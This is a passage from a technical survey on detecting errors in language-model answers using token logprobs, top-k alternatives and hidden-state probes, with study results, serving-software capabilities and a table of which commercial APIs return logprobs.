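These comparisons do not isolate how much the alternatives add to the written token's own probability. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this more directly with LOS-Net, a small neural network with about a million parameters. At each position, the network receives the $k$ highest probabilities in order, along with the probability and rank of the written token. They also trained two reduced versions that received only the written token's probability and rank. The test covered three models and three tasks: answering questions that combine several facts, naming the actor who played a role, and labeling film reviews as positive or negative.

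LOS-Net had a higher AUROC than the better of the two reduced versions in all nine combinations. The gain averaged 0.037 and ranged from 0.005 to 0.099. The reduced versions still used the written token's rank, which depends on the alternatives, so the alternatives probably add more to a plain logprob than these gains suggest.

Training mattered even more on some tasks. When Mistral 7B labelled film reviews, the best simple score (an average, minimum or maximum of the written tokens' probabilities or logits) had an AUROC of 0.57. A reduced network reached 0.91 and LOS-Net reached 0.95. Most of that improvement came from learning how to interpret the written tokens, and each network needed up to 10,000 labelled answers to learn this.

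### How detection changes with the number of candidates

Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LOS-Net with 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 candidates per position. AUROC either stayed about the same or rose slightly with $k$, so ten candidates gave most of the benefit. Moslonka and Garnier found a similar pattern over a lower range of $k$, with AUROC generally rising at first and, for several models, levelling off at about 8 to 10 candidates.

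*HALT* gives the most detailed figures. It treats an answer as a time series, with 20 logprobs at each position, and adds five calculated features, including the rank of the written token and the renormalised entropy. A recurrent neural network with 5 million parameters reads the sequence in both directions, so later tokens can affect how it processes earlier ones. The network then averages its internal values over the 15% of positions where they are largest and outputs a probability that the answer is wrong.

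The researchers trained the network on about 60,000 labelled responses from four types of task: chat, descriptions of data, summaries and question answering. They tested it on ten types, including mathematics, logic and programming problems that were not in its training data. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting wrong answers and for recognising correct ones. For wrong answers, the F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). Unlike AUROC, macro-F1 depends on the chosen threshold, so the two are not comparable.

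| Candidates per position | F1 on all answers together | Average F1 over ten task types | Probability covered, range over 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.546 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.556 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 0.658 | 0.604 | 93–99% |
| 15 | 0.661 | 0.612 | 94–99% |
| 20 | 0.670 | 0.630 | 95–99.7% |

When all answers are scored together, more than half of the total gain comes from going from 1 candidate to 5. The average over task types hardly changes at that step and rises most between 5 and 10. The two measures differ because the first gives more weight to task types with many answers. Going from 10 to 20 candidates adds 0.012 on one measure and 0.026 on the other, but some of this gain may be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals for individual task types extend at least 0.04 in each direction. *HALT* did not test more than 20 candidates, so the table doesn't show where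 the improvement ends.

Adding the five features one at a time gave some indication of what the alternatives contribute. The largest gain in overall F1, from 0.618 to 0.647, came from the entropy of the alternatives, excluding the written token. This entropy is low when one alternative stands out and high when many are equally likely, so it distinguishes the contested position from the scattered one.

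Keeping the positions in order seemed to matter more than the number of candidates, though the difference in F1 exaggerates how much information the order contains. The recurrent network reached an F1 of 0.593 with a single logprob per position, while models given only summary statistics for each answer reached at most 0.430. Those models scored below random guessing, which reached 0.507, partly because their thresholds did not suit the new tasks. On some tasks they put almost every answer in the same class.

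### The writer's confidence and a reader's surprise

The F1 scores above come from existing labelled texts, many of which the model being measured did not write. To obtain logprobs, the researchers fed each text through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probabilities it gave at every position, a procedure called teacher forcing. These probabilities measure how predictable the text was to Llama, not how confident the original writer was.

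The probabilities a model assigns when reading a text can differ from those of the model that wrote it. The writing model may have given a high probability to a name that gets a low one from the reading model, and an unusual style can lower the reading model's probabilities without making the text false. The texts were not especially unusual for Llama, since only about 2% of their tokens fell outside its 19 most likely alternatives. But even if a reading model's probabilities detect errors well, a writing model's may not work equally well.

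Teacher forcing also needs an interface that scores text supplied by the user. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but an API that returns logprobs only for generated tokens doesn't allow it, whatever the value of $k$.

In a smaller set of tests, *HALT* scored answers that Llama had written itself, which is the usual situation for an error detector. Its AUROC was 0.90 on questions about short passages (SQuAD), but only 0.65 on questions asked in conversation (CoQA) and 0.59 on news summaries (XSUM). SelfCheckGPT, which compared each answer with 20 sampled ones, scored 0.65, 0.91 and 0.68 on the same datasets. Neither method was reliably better, and small differences mean little because the SelfCheckGPT figures come from a separate study.

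The trained detectors also do worse on models they weren't trained on. When the network trained on Llama's logprobs received those of Qwen 2.5 7B, its F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540. The reverse swap reduced F1 from 0.627 to 0.51, about the level of random guessing. Without retraining, LOS-Net did worse than simple probability scores on new models and datasets. After less than a minute of further training, it beat them in most cases, but this training requires labelled answers and the new model's logprobs.

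### One answer against ten

Scores based on the alternatives would be especially useful if they could replace repeated sampling. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) tested whether the first token of a short answer already contains most of the information that sampling provides. For a question such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", the first token often determines which name follows, so if the model might give several names, its probability should be divided among their first tokens.

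Their score uses the 100 most likely tokens at the first position that is not a space, punctuation or a prefix such as "Answer:". It renormalises their probabilities and converts the entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{\hat{H}_{100}}{\ln 100}$$

The comparison covered three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, the second of which includes many obscure facts. The main alternative, semantic agreement, sampled ten more answers and used another model to measure how many had the same meaning as the original. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for semantic agreement and 0.700 for confidence the model stated in words. First-token confidence led semantic agreement by 0.036 on PopQA and 0.016 on TriviaQA, and the lead was statistically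 significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

Adding semantic agreement to first-token confidence raised the average AUROC by only 0.021, so the ten additional answers contained little new information about these questions. First-token confidence alone took about one eleventh as much computation to generate, since the model wrote one answer instead of eleven, and it did not need a second model to compare meanings.

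This is good evidence for short factual answers, but Gabriel and Wang did not include sequence probability or the first token's own logprob in the comparison, so their results do not show that the alternatives were necessary. They also did not vary $k$, which matters because most APIs that return logprobs stop at 20 candidates or fewer, and a model may spread its probability over many more at the first token of a name. The top 20 might rank answers almost as well as the top 100, but someone would have to test it. The method also depends on the format of the answer, since the first token may reflect only a choice of wording.

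Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use every position instead. Their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) combines an answer's mean token entropy $\bar{H}$ with its maximum $H_{\max}$:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{H})\,F_0(H_{\max})}$$

$F_0(x)$ is the share of tokens in a reference set of answers that have an entropy of $x$ or less. Suppose an answer's mean entropy is higher than that of 60% of reference tokens, and its maximum is higher than that of 98%. Its CES is then the square root of 0.60 × 0.98, or about 0.77. Including the maximum keeps one very uncertain token from being averaged out. One version takes its reference tokens only from answers labelled correct, while an unsupervised version uses all answers, so it needs no labels.

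Villani and colleagues tested CES with ten models on eight datasets of questions and maths problems, usually with 500 answers for each combination. They used the full distributions of six open-weight models and the top 20 logprobs of four OpenAI models. Over all 80 experiments, the unsupervised version had a median AUROC of 0.653. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of several methods that sample ten answers, including semantic entropy, though it needed only the original answer.

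It also barely improved on perplexity and mean entropy, two simpler scores that both had a median AUROC of 0.652. In the detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, their AUROCs are identical on all eight datasets, which would be a strange coincidence for two different quantities. The researchers may have computed "perplexity" from the entropies instead of the written tokens' logprobs. If so, the experiment shows that the maximum and the reference distribution add little to mean entropy, but not whether entropy is better than written-token probability.

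The evaluation used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to measure AUROC. This overlap is a more serious problem for the version that uses labels, but that version did no better than the unsupervised one. CES also becomes less reliable when an answer has fewer than ten tokens, so it does not suit the one-name answers on which first-token confidence did well.

The median AUROC was 0.669 for the OpenAI models and 0.642 for the open-weight ones, so CES can still work when only 20 candidates are available. This does not mean that 20 candidates are better than the full distribution, because the two groups also differed in decoding settings and in the model that graded the answers.

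All of these scores take very little computation once the logprobs are available. Moslonka and Garnier measured about 80 microseconds per answer for WEPR, compared with at least ten seconds for SelfCheckGPT. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured a few tens of microseconds for LOS-Net, while Mistral 7B took about 1.9 seconds to write an answer. Neither timing includes the work of collecting labelled examples, which usually takes more effort than running a trained detector.

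### When one, five or twenty candidates are enough

One logprob per written token is a reasonable choice for short factual answers generated with greedy decoding. Sequence probability works well there, and it has no threshold or weights that depend on $k$. The leading alternatives can still improve a trained detector a little, as the entropy features did for TRACE+. That gain may not justify changing providers, but the alternatives are worth using if the provider already returns them with the answer.

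Five candidates are enough to compute a margin and show a reviewer the main rivals, which is useful when a single date, number or symbol matters. Kaltchenko had GPT-4o transcribe scanned pages of mathematics and requested five or ten candidates per token. If the missing probability exceeded 0.1, the software requested more candidates the next time. The method averages entropy over short stretches of text, usually ten tokens long, and highlights the highest-entropy stretches. The vast majority of transcription errors fell inside a few of the highlighted stretches, although the test used only a small, hand-picked set of pages.

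That precaution is sensible because entropy calculated from five candidates can be badly misleading when the distribution is wide, but it is not always possible. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that providers that returned logprobs gave 5, 8 or 20 of them. A developer limited to five should keep the missing probability as a separate feature or add the lower limit described above.

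Ten candidates give trained detectors most of the measured benefit on question answering, and twenty are a safer choice for a mixture of tasks. Results from WEPR, LOS-Net and *HALT* all support this, though they come mainly from open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The case for using the alternatives is weaker without labelled examples, because none of these experiments clearly shows that the usual untrained score, mean top-k entropy, beats sequence probability.

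In the LOS-Net experiments, using more than 20 candidates improved results only slightly, if at all, even at 1,000. The main open question is whether more candidates would improve first-token confidence. A developer with an open-weight model could answer it with little compute by scoring the same labelled answers with 20 candidates and then with 100.

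## What open weights add: the whole distribution and the model's activations

Seeing the whole distribution is only a minor reason to run a model's weights, because twenty candidates per token already give a detector most of the benefit of seeing the alternatives. A stronger reason is access to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes the distribution. A probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers, might detect errors that barely show in the probabilities.

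### What one pass makes available

A user who has all the logits can calculate the exact token entropy without estimating any missing probability. The user can also look up any token's probability. If the model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, a detector can compare the probabilities of all four option letters, even if one falls outside the top 20.

Raw logits also contain one number that logprobs don't. At a temperature of 1, the two are related by

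$$\ell_i = z_i - \ln\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)$$

The last term reflects the overall level of the logits at that position. None of the experiments described so far separately measures how much this term helps detect errors.

Each layer of the network also produces a hidden state for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Including the embedding, which represents the token before the first layer, the model produces 135,168 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the hidden states for a 500-token answer take up about 135 megabytes, a little less than the 152 megabytes for the logits of Qwen3-8B.

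Finally, the attention weights give the share each earlier token contributes when a layer combines information from across the text. A detector could use them to check how much a summary draws on its source, although a high weight doesn't prove that the model used the token's content correctly. The number of weights grows with the square of the text's length, and fast serving software usually computes them in blocks without storing the full set.

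Software normally discards these numbers once it has used them. Recovering them later requires running the finished text through the model again, which counts as an extra model call. To avoid that call, the operator has to set up the recording before the model writes the answer.

### What serving software returns

Most people who run open weights use existing serving software, and each program has its own limits. The table lists the main options.

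| Software | Alternatives per token | Also available |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 20 by default; the whole vocabulary if the operator removes the cap | Raw logits, logprobs of supplied text, hidden states saved to a file |
| SGLang | Any number up to the whole vocabulary | Logprobs of supplied text, hidden states if the operator enables them |
| TensorRT-LLM | Number set in the request | Hidden states, attention weights |
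| llama.cpp server | Number set in the request; 0 by default | Probabilities after the sampling settings take effect |
| Ollama | 0 to 20; 0 by default | Logprob of the written token |
| Text Generation Inference | 5 by default; the operator can raise the cap | Logprobs of the prompt, if the operator enables them |
| Transformers | The whole vocabulary | Hidden states |

vLLM, a widely used open-source server, takes its default cap of 20 from OpenAI's API. An operator can remove the cap by setting it to −1, but the server may then run out of memory. A 500-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would come with 75 million logprobs. A user who cares about a few particular tokens has a cheaper option, since vLLM can return the logprobs of up to 128 tokens that the user names. It always includes the written token as well, so a request for the top 20 may return 21 values.

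The same software can score text that the user supplies in the prompt. *HALT* relied on this method, called teacher forcing. It is useful when the text came from another model, because the user can score it with one pass of a second model and doesn't have to call the first again.

SGLang, a similar open-source server, lets users choose how many candidates each request returns, up to the full vocabulary. It also has a deterministic mode that prevents the small numerical differences between runs that Hydari and Iqbal described, so an answer close to a detector's threshold won't be flagged on one run and passed on the next.

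Hidden states take more preparation because SGLang returns them only if the operator enabled the feature when starting the server. The operator can also attach custom code to chosen layers. A probe could run inside that code, so the hidden states would never have to leave the server.

vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, a page of its documentation, describes a different approach. The server saves the hidden states of chosen layers to a file and returns the file's location. By default it saves them only for the prompt, so a user who wants to probe the answer has to request the output tokens as well. The operator also has to turn off chunked prefill, a feature that processes long prompts in pieces.

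In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms explains that hidden states are too large to send in an ordinary response. Those from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 megabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens. The developers built the extraction feature mainly to train draft models, which are small models that speed up a large model's writing by proposing tokens for it to check. Extraction uses the setting that would otherwise specify a draft model, so a server that records hidden states may have to give up that speedup.

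A probe needs much less data than this. One hidden state from one layer of Qwen3-8B takes up about 8 kilobytes.

The other programs differ mainly in which outputs they leave out. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, a documentation page for its TensorRT-LLM software, lists hidden states and attention weights as optional outputs. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, returns at most 20 alternatives for each token. The llama.cpp server returns the probabilities of the top candidates on request. The code change *server : fix logprobs, make it OAI-compatible* covers an option to return them after the sampling settings are applied, which can make them differ from the model's original probabilities.

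Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, makes a server called Text Generation Inference and a library called Transformers. In *Add scores output from TGI*, Jerome (2026) asked on the company's forum how to get full scores from the server. A reply explained that the server's public interface offers only logprobs and a limited number of alternatives, and recommended running the model directly in Transformers to get scores for the whole vocabulary. Transformers can also provide hidden states, but Schmitt-Ulms points out that it lacks vLLM's performance optimisations and that its hidden states can differ slightly from vLLM's.

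### Open weights on someone else's server

Whoever runs the server chooses these settings. A company that sells access to an open-weight model may return as little information as the provider of a closed model, even though anyone can download the open model's weights.

Groq, for example, sells fast access to open-weight models, but its models did not return logprobs when a user, Verdi, requested them in *Add support for logprobs in model API response*. Verdi wanted to use a language model as a grader and compute its score from the probabilities of the possible grades, as OpenAI's API allowed. The request is undated, so Groq may have added logprobs since. Other hosts do offer them. The documentation for LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, describes a setting for requesting a chosen number of top logprobs per token from Fireworks, another host of open-weight models.

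Even a user who chooses the serving software can lose access to token probabilities. One user, Jerome, deployed Hugging Face's server on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models, and received only text. People who replied to Jerome suggested that the request may not have asked for token details, or that the layer that translates between Google's format and the server's may have dropped them. A developer can test for this before building a detector by requesting one alternative per token and checking whether the response contains it.

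When a model is built into a phone or laptop, its weights are on the device, but an app can read only what the operating system's interface returns. If the interface returns only text, the app has text-only access.

### How a probe works

Probing is older than today's chatbots. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, credits linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio in 2017. Researchers later used them to test whether a model's activations contained information about grammar, and then about whether a statement was true. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) cites work on truthfulness from 2023.

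To build a probe for errors, a developer first collects answers and labels each one right or wrong. The developer then records a hidden state for each answer, often the one at the last token, because that position can draw on everything before it. Logistic regression learns one weight for each number in the hidden state. If $x$ is the hidden state, rescaled so that each of its numbers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, the risk score is

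$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w \cdot x + b))}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, and the probe had learned weights of 0.8 and −1.0 and a constant of −0.9. The weighted sum plus the constant is 0.56, which gives a risk of 0.64.

Once the hidden state is available, a probe adds almost no computation. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights, so scoring an answer takes about 4,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 8 billion for every token the model writes.

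The developer doesn't know in advance which layer works best. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to a model's answers, gives a typical procedure. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, trains a separate probe on every layer, and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. Because every question appears once with each label, the probe can't succeed just by recognising hard questions. However, the model may not have written the correct answer, so the probe may learn how the model processes an answer it reads rather than one it writes. The same difference affected *HALT*'s logprobs.

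Another way to find a useful direction in the activations is to compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does this with linear artificial tomography. This method subtracts the model's hidden state for a failing program from its hidden state for a passing one, repeats this for many problems, and finds the direction in which the differences vary most. A new program's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction.

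Probes have so many weights that only their results on new questions are informative. With 2,560 weights and 444 training examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the training examples perfectly, even with random labels.

### Finding planted errors

Goel and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect mistakes that did not show up in a model's output. They generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, on topics such as percentages, fractions and compound interest. In the clean version of each problem, the earlier steps in the conversation were correct. In the other versions, they replaced one step with a wrong result and carried the mistake through the later steps. Of the resulting 1,400 conversations, 900 contained a planted mistake.

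Each wrong result was one too high, came from the wrong operation, had the wrong unit, was ten times too large, or used the wrong percentage, such as 80% instead of 20%.

The study used four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen3-4B, ran both with and without written reasoning before its answer. The probe read hidden states from the prompt, which contained the planted mistake, and had to distinguish clean prompts from corrupted ones. Goel and colleagues compared it with six scores computed from the tokens that the model wrote next:

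- the highest token entropy in the output
- the mean token entropy
- the mean token entropy of the first 20 tokens
- the lowest probability of a top candidate
- the average margin between the top two candidates
- the average negative logprob of the written tokens

The table gives AUROCs. The last column shows how well the same probe predicted whether a planted mistake would change the final answer from right to wrong.

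| Model | Best layer | Planted mistake: probe | Planted mistake: best output score | Spoiled final answer: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 of 28 | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 32 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22 of 36 | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 of 36 | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 19 of 36 | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe separated clean prompts from corrupted ones almost perfectly, while the output scores did little better than guessing. The probe was not memorising particular problems, since its AUROC changed by at most 0.003 when Goel and colleagues kept all versions of a problem out of the training data. When they trained it on four kinds of mistake and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC was still at least 0.916 on every model. The hardest kind to detect was a result that was one too high, which a human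 reader would also be most likely to miss.

The probe had two advantages in this comparison, though. It was trained on labelled examples and applied to the text that contained the mistake, while the output scores were untrained and used only the model's next reply. A wrong result in the prompt may have an unusually low logprob, and both vLLM and SGLang can return logprobs for prompt tokens. Goel and colleagues did not test that logprob as a score, so it is unclear whether finding a planted mistake requires activations. One of their output scores, the highest token entropy, also looks faulty. Its AUROC was exactly 0.500 on both tests for both Llama models, as it would be if the score were the same for every answer.

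The last column matters more for an error detector, and there the probe did no better than guessing. In a related test, it flagged 96% to 100% of the conversations with a planted mistake, whether or not the mistake made the final answer wrong. A user would know from these flags that something earlier was wrong, but not whether to trust the answer.

The activations may still contain information about the final answer. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to recognise corrupted prompts and did not report results for one trained on the final outcome. Their definition of failure also makes the test harder to interpret. As the formula is written, a mistake counts as causing a failure only if the model solves the clean version of the problem and gets the corrupted version wrong. Problems that the model got wrong both times therefore count as non-failures. The models without written reasoning solved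 only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so their non-failures would be mostly wrong answers.

The study does not report what share of errors only the probe caught, which a developer would need to know to decide whether to add a probe to a detector that already uses logprobs. The share can't be calculated from AUROCs, because it depends on each detector's threshold and on how often both flag the same answer.

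Written reasoning left the probe's AUROC almost unchanged but reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 27.9% to 1.2% on corrupted problems and by more than half on clean ones. Reasoning normally helps with arithmetic, and the outputs averaged only about 90 tokens, so the model may have been cut off before it reached an answer. This result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections, all of which require the model to generate more text. When their software discarded the corrupted step and had the model rewrite it, the share of conversations the probe flagged fell to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. The probe detects a pattern that accompanies the planted mistake, though that pattern may not be what makes the final answer wrong.

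The most natural use for such a probe is in an agent, a system in which a model works through many steps and reads its own earlier output. An alarm from the probe could prompt a check of those steps before the agent continues. But the researchers wrote these mistakes themselves, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect because the model assigned them enough probability to write them.

### Predicting errors before the answer is complete

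Some probes use the model's activations from before it has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. For each task, the researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and they trained a probe to predict from it whether the model's first program would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.881 over 50 random train-test splits of the tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so length explains only part of the probe's performance.

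This result looks much better than the AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.64 that Ou and colleagues found for sequence probability and perplexity on whole programs, although the models and tasks were different. But the probe is applied at the end of the prompt, before the model has written a program, so it can only estimate how likely the model is to fail the task. A right and a wrong program for the same task would get the same score, so the probe would not help a reviewer choose between them. It would be useful for sending hard tasks to a stronger model.

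*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes partway through an answer. Its model, Ouro-RLTT, is looped, meaning it passes each token through the same layers several times. The test used 412 answers that had not stated a result after 48 tokens. Of these, 45 turned out to be wrong. The table compares three ways of predicting at 48 tokens whether an answer would be correct.

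| What the classifier read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean and minimum logprob of the first 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Words in the prompt and the first 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |

The logprobs were almost useless here, probably because the opening of a solution often just restates the problem. The hidden states did clearly better, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for their lead over logprobs runs from 0.129 to 0.365, and for their lead over the word-based classifier from 0.032 to 0.206. In comparisons between answers to different questions, hidden states do not beat every method that reads the visible text, according to the study.

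Activations have had a much smaller advantage on finished answers. In both the TRACE experiments and the tests by Li and colleagues, activations did about as well as probabilities on average. One explanation is that the logprobs of a few important tokens in a finished short answer already reflect the model's uncertainty. The tokens at the start of a long solution reflect little of it, so a probe can add more information.

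### Training a probe without an answer key

Semantic entropy probes, introduced in 2024, predict semantic entropy rather than correctness. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. To train a probe, a developer calculates the semantic entropy for many questions and labels each value high or low. The probe then learns to predict that label from the hidden states of a single answer.

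The extra sampling happens only during training. In use, the probe needs just the hidden states from the original answer, so it satisfies the rule against extra model calls. It also needs no answer key, which makes it practical for subjects where grading is expensive.

The drawback is that even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss misconceptions that the model repeats consistently, because semantic entropy misses them too. A probe trained on correctness could in principle detect them, provided the training data contained similar errors and their activations differed consistently from those of correct answers.

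### What a probe costs to build and maintain

Most of the work in building an ordinary probe is labelling answers. Software can label programs automatically by running them against their tests, but medical or legal answers may need an expert to grade them. The number of wrong answers is often the limiting factor, because a developer may have to grade hundreds of an accurate model's answers to find a few dozen mistakes. In the looped-model study, for example, 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

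A probe also works with only one model. The hidden states in the experiments by Goel and colleagues ranged from 2,048 to 4,096 numbers, so a probe for one model often can't accept the hidden states of another. Even when the sizes match, the numbers have different meanings, because each model develops its own internal representation during training. The best layer to probe also varied, from about 39% of the way through Llama 3.2 3B to 64% of the way through Qwen3-4B. A developer who replaces the model has to record new activations and train a new probe. Recording them with the same serving software that will run the model is safest, because there are small mismatches between Transformers and vLLM.

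Unfamiliar questions are a greater risk, because nothing in the probe's output shows that it has stopped working. A probe learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, including features that have little to do with correctness. Prompt length predicted failure in the programming study, and the words used predicted it in the looped-model study. If long prompts are hard in the training data but easy in a new subject, a probe that relies on length will flag correct answers there. The transfer results from Goel and colleagues are encouraging, but the new kinds of mistake they tested appeared in the same family of arithmetic problems.

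Detectors trained on logprobs, such as TRACE+, have the same weakness. But a probe has far more weights than TRACE+ has features, so it has more ways to learn a pattern specific to its training questions.

The best protection is to test the probe on the kinds of change that will occur in use. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) provides a useful design for medical questions. It examines changes in language style, medical specialty and source material, and compares the probe with scores that need only the model's output, such as the mean entropy of up to 20 tokens. If a probe does well in cardiology but falls below that simple score in dermatology, training it on labelled data has brought no benefit in dermatology.

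Unlike the other studies, this one and the one that uses linear artificial tomography read the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks the model to judge an answer. If the same model wrote the answer, judging it takes an extra model call. A developer who wants to avoid that call has to train the probe on activations from the original answer, and can't assume that accuracy measured with a judging prompt will carry over.

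A developer who has labelled answers can check whether a probe is worthwhile before changing the server. They first train a small classifier on features such as the mean logprob, the minimum logprob and the length of the answer, and measure its AUROC on subjects held out of the training data. They then run the model in Transformers on the same questions, train a probe on its hidden states and test it on the same held-out subjects. Recording activations in production makes sense only if the probe's AUROC is higher by enough to justify the extra storage, slower serving and retraining whenever the model changes.

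## What commercial APIs return, and why they return less than before

Many of the strongest models have no public weights, so developers can see only what the provider's API returns. OpenAI and Google used to return logprobs with most of their main models, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3 models return none. Several older or smaller models still return them, often only with particular settings. Both companies have changed access to logprobs more than once, sometimes without an announcement.

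### Who returns what

The table gives the most recent evidence for each model, from providers' documentation, developers' tests or published accounts. The largest k is the maximum number of candidates a request can return for each token.

| Provider | Model | Logprob of written token | Largest k | Conditions | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Newer than OpenAI's GPT-6 guidance | November 2026 |
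| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | Reasoning is always on | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Probably | Unconfirmed | Reasoning off | Autumn 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not at high reasoning effort | None | Unconfirmed with reasoning off | Summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Yes | 1 in one test, 20 in another | Reasoning off | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex | Yes | 1 | Reasoning off | March 2026 |
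| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | Yes | 5 | Reasoning off | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | No | None | | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 | | Summer 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Newer than the last reply on Google's forum | November 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | None | | August 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20 | Access has varied between Google's APIs | August 2026 |
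| Anthropic | Claude models | No | None | | 2026 |
| Cohere | Models on its own API | Yes | None | Written tokens only | Early 2026 |

Most of OpenAI's conditions concern reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much of this text the model writes, and "none" turns reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says to remove any request for logprobs from calls to GPT-6 models unless reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists logprobs, custom temperatures and the "none" setting among the features that GPT-6 Astra lacks.

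GPT-6.1 Sol also has no setting to turn reasoning off, so it cannot return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the setting, so under the rule they should return logprobs when reasoning is off. The guide doesn't guarantee this, however, and earlier OpenAI models with the same setting have failed on some requests.

Anthropic has never returned logprobs, according to an article on the limits of model APIs that the technology publisher O'Reilly republished from a Substack newsletter.

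OpenAI also sells a different kind of confidence figure through its Decisions API, which became generally available on October 22, 2026. The API uses GPT-6 Luna to answer narrow questions about text, images or structured data. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an answer can be the estimated probability that a condition is true, a choice from the developer's list of options, or a score against a rubric. Willison (2026), in *Release*, gives the example of asking whether a picture of two pelicans contains any mammals, for which the API returned a probability of 0.0.

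That probability is for a condition the developer describes, such as "this answer contains an error". It does not measure how confident a model was in the tokens of an answer it had already written. To check an answer this way, the developer has to send it in a new request, which goes to a second model if GPT-6 Astra wrote the answer and back to the same model if GPT-6 Luna did.

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) tested how well the Decisions API finds errors in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. The API separated failures from successes better than the five other decision models tested. Husain and Saha warn against accepting the default threshold of 0.50, because a model that gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every success a score of 0.10 ranks the logs perfectly but flags no failures at that threshold.

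### OpenAI's logprobs, from GPT-4 to GPT-6

*Using logprobs*, a worked example OpenAI published for developers in December 2023, limits k, the number of most likely tokens returned at each position, to between 0 and 5. The cap later rose to 20. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, one user on OpenAI's developer forum confirms that a request for 20 works on GPT-4.1 nano.

Reasoning models did not return logprobs. In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one developer described losing them on moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, after using them to judge the answers of a system that looks up documents before responding. According to a reply, no OpenAI reasoning model had offered them, starting with the first, o1-preview. GPT-5-chat, a variant that does not reason, did not return them either.

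OpenAI returns no logprobs for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, but it does for several of their successors. O'Reilly's article is too broad in stating that OpenAI returns none for "GPT 5 models". In March 2026, a developer tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 for a thread called *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, and all four returned the logprob of each written token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five candidates, while the other three produced a server error when a request asked for more than one. Pawar and colleagues ran into the same limit with GPT-5.4.

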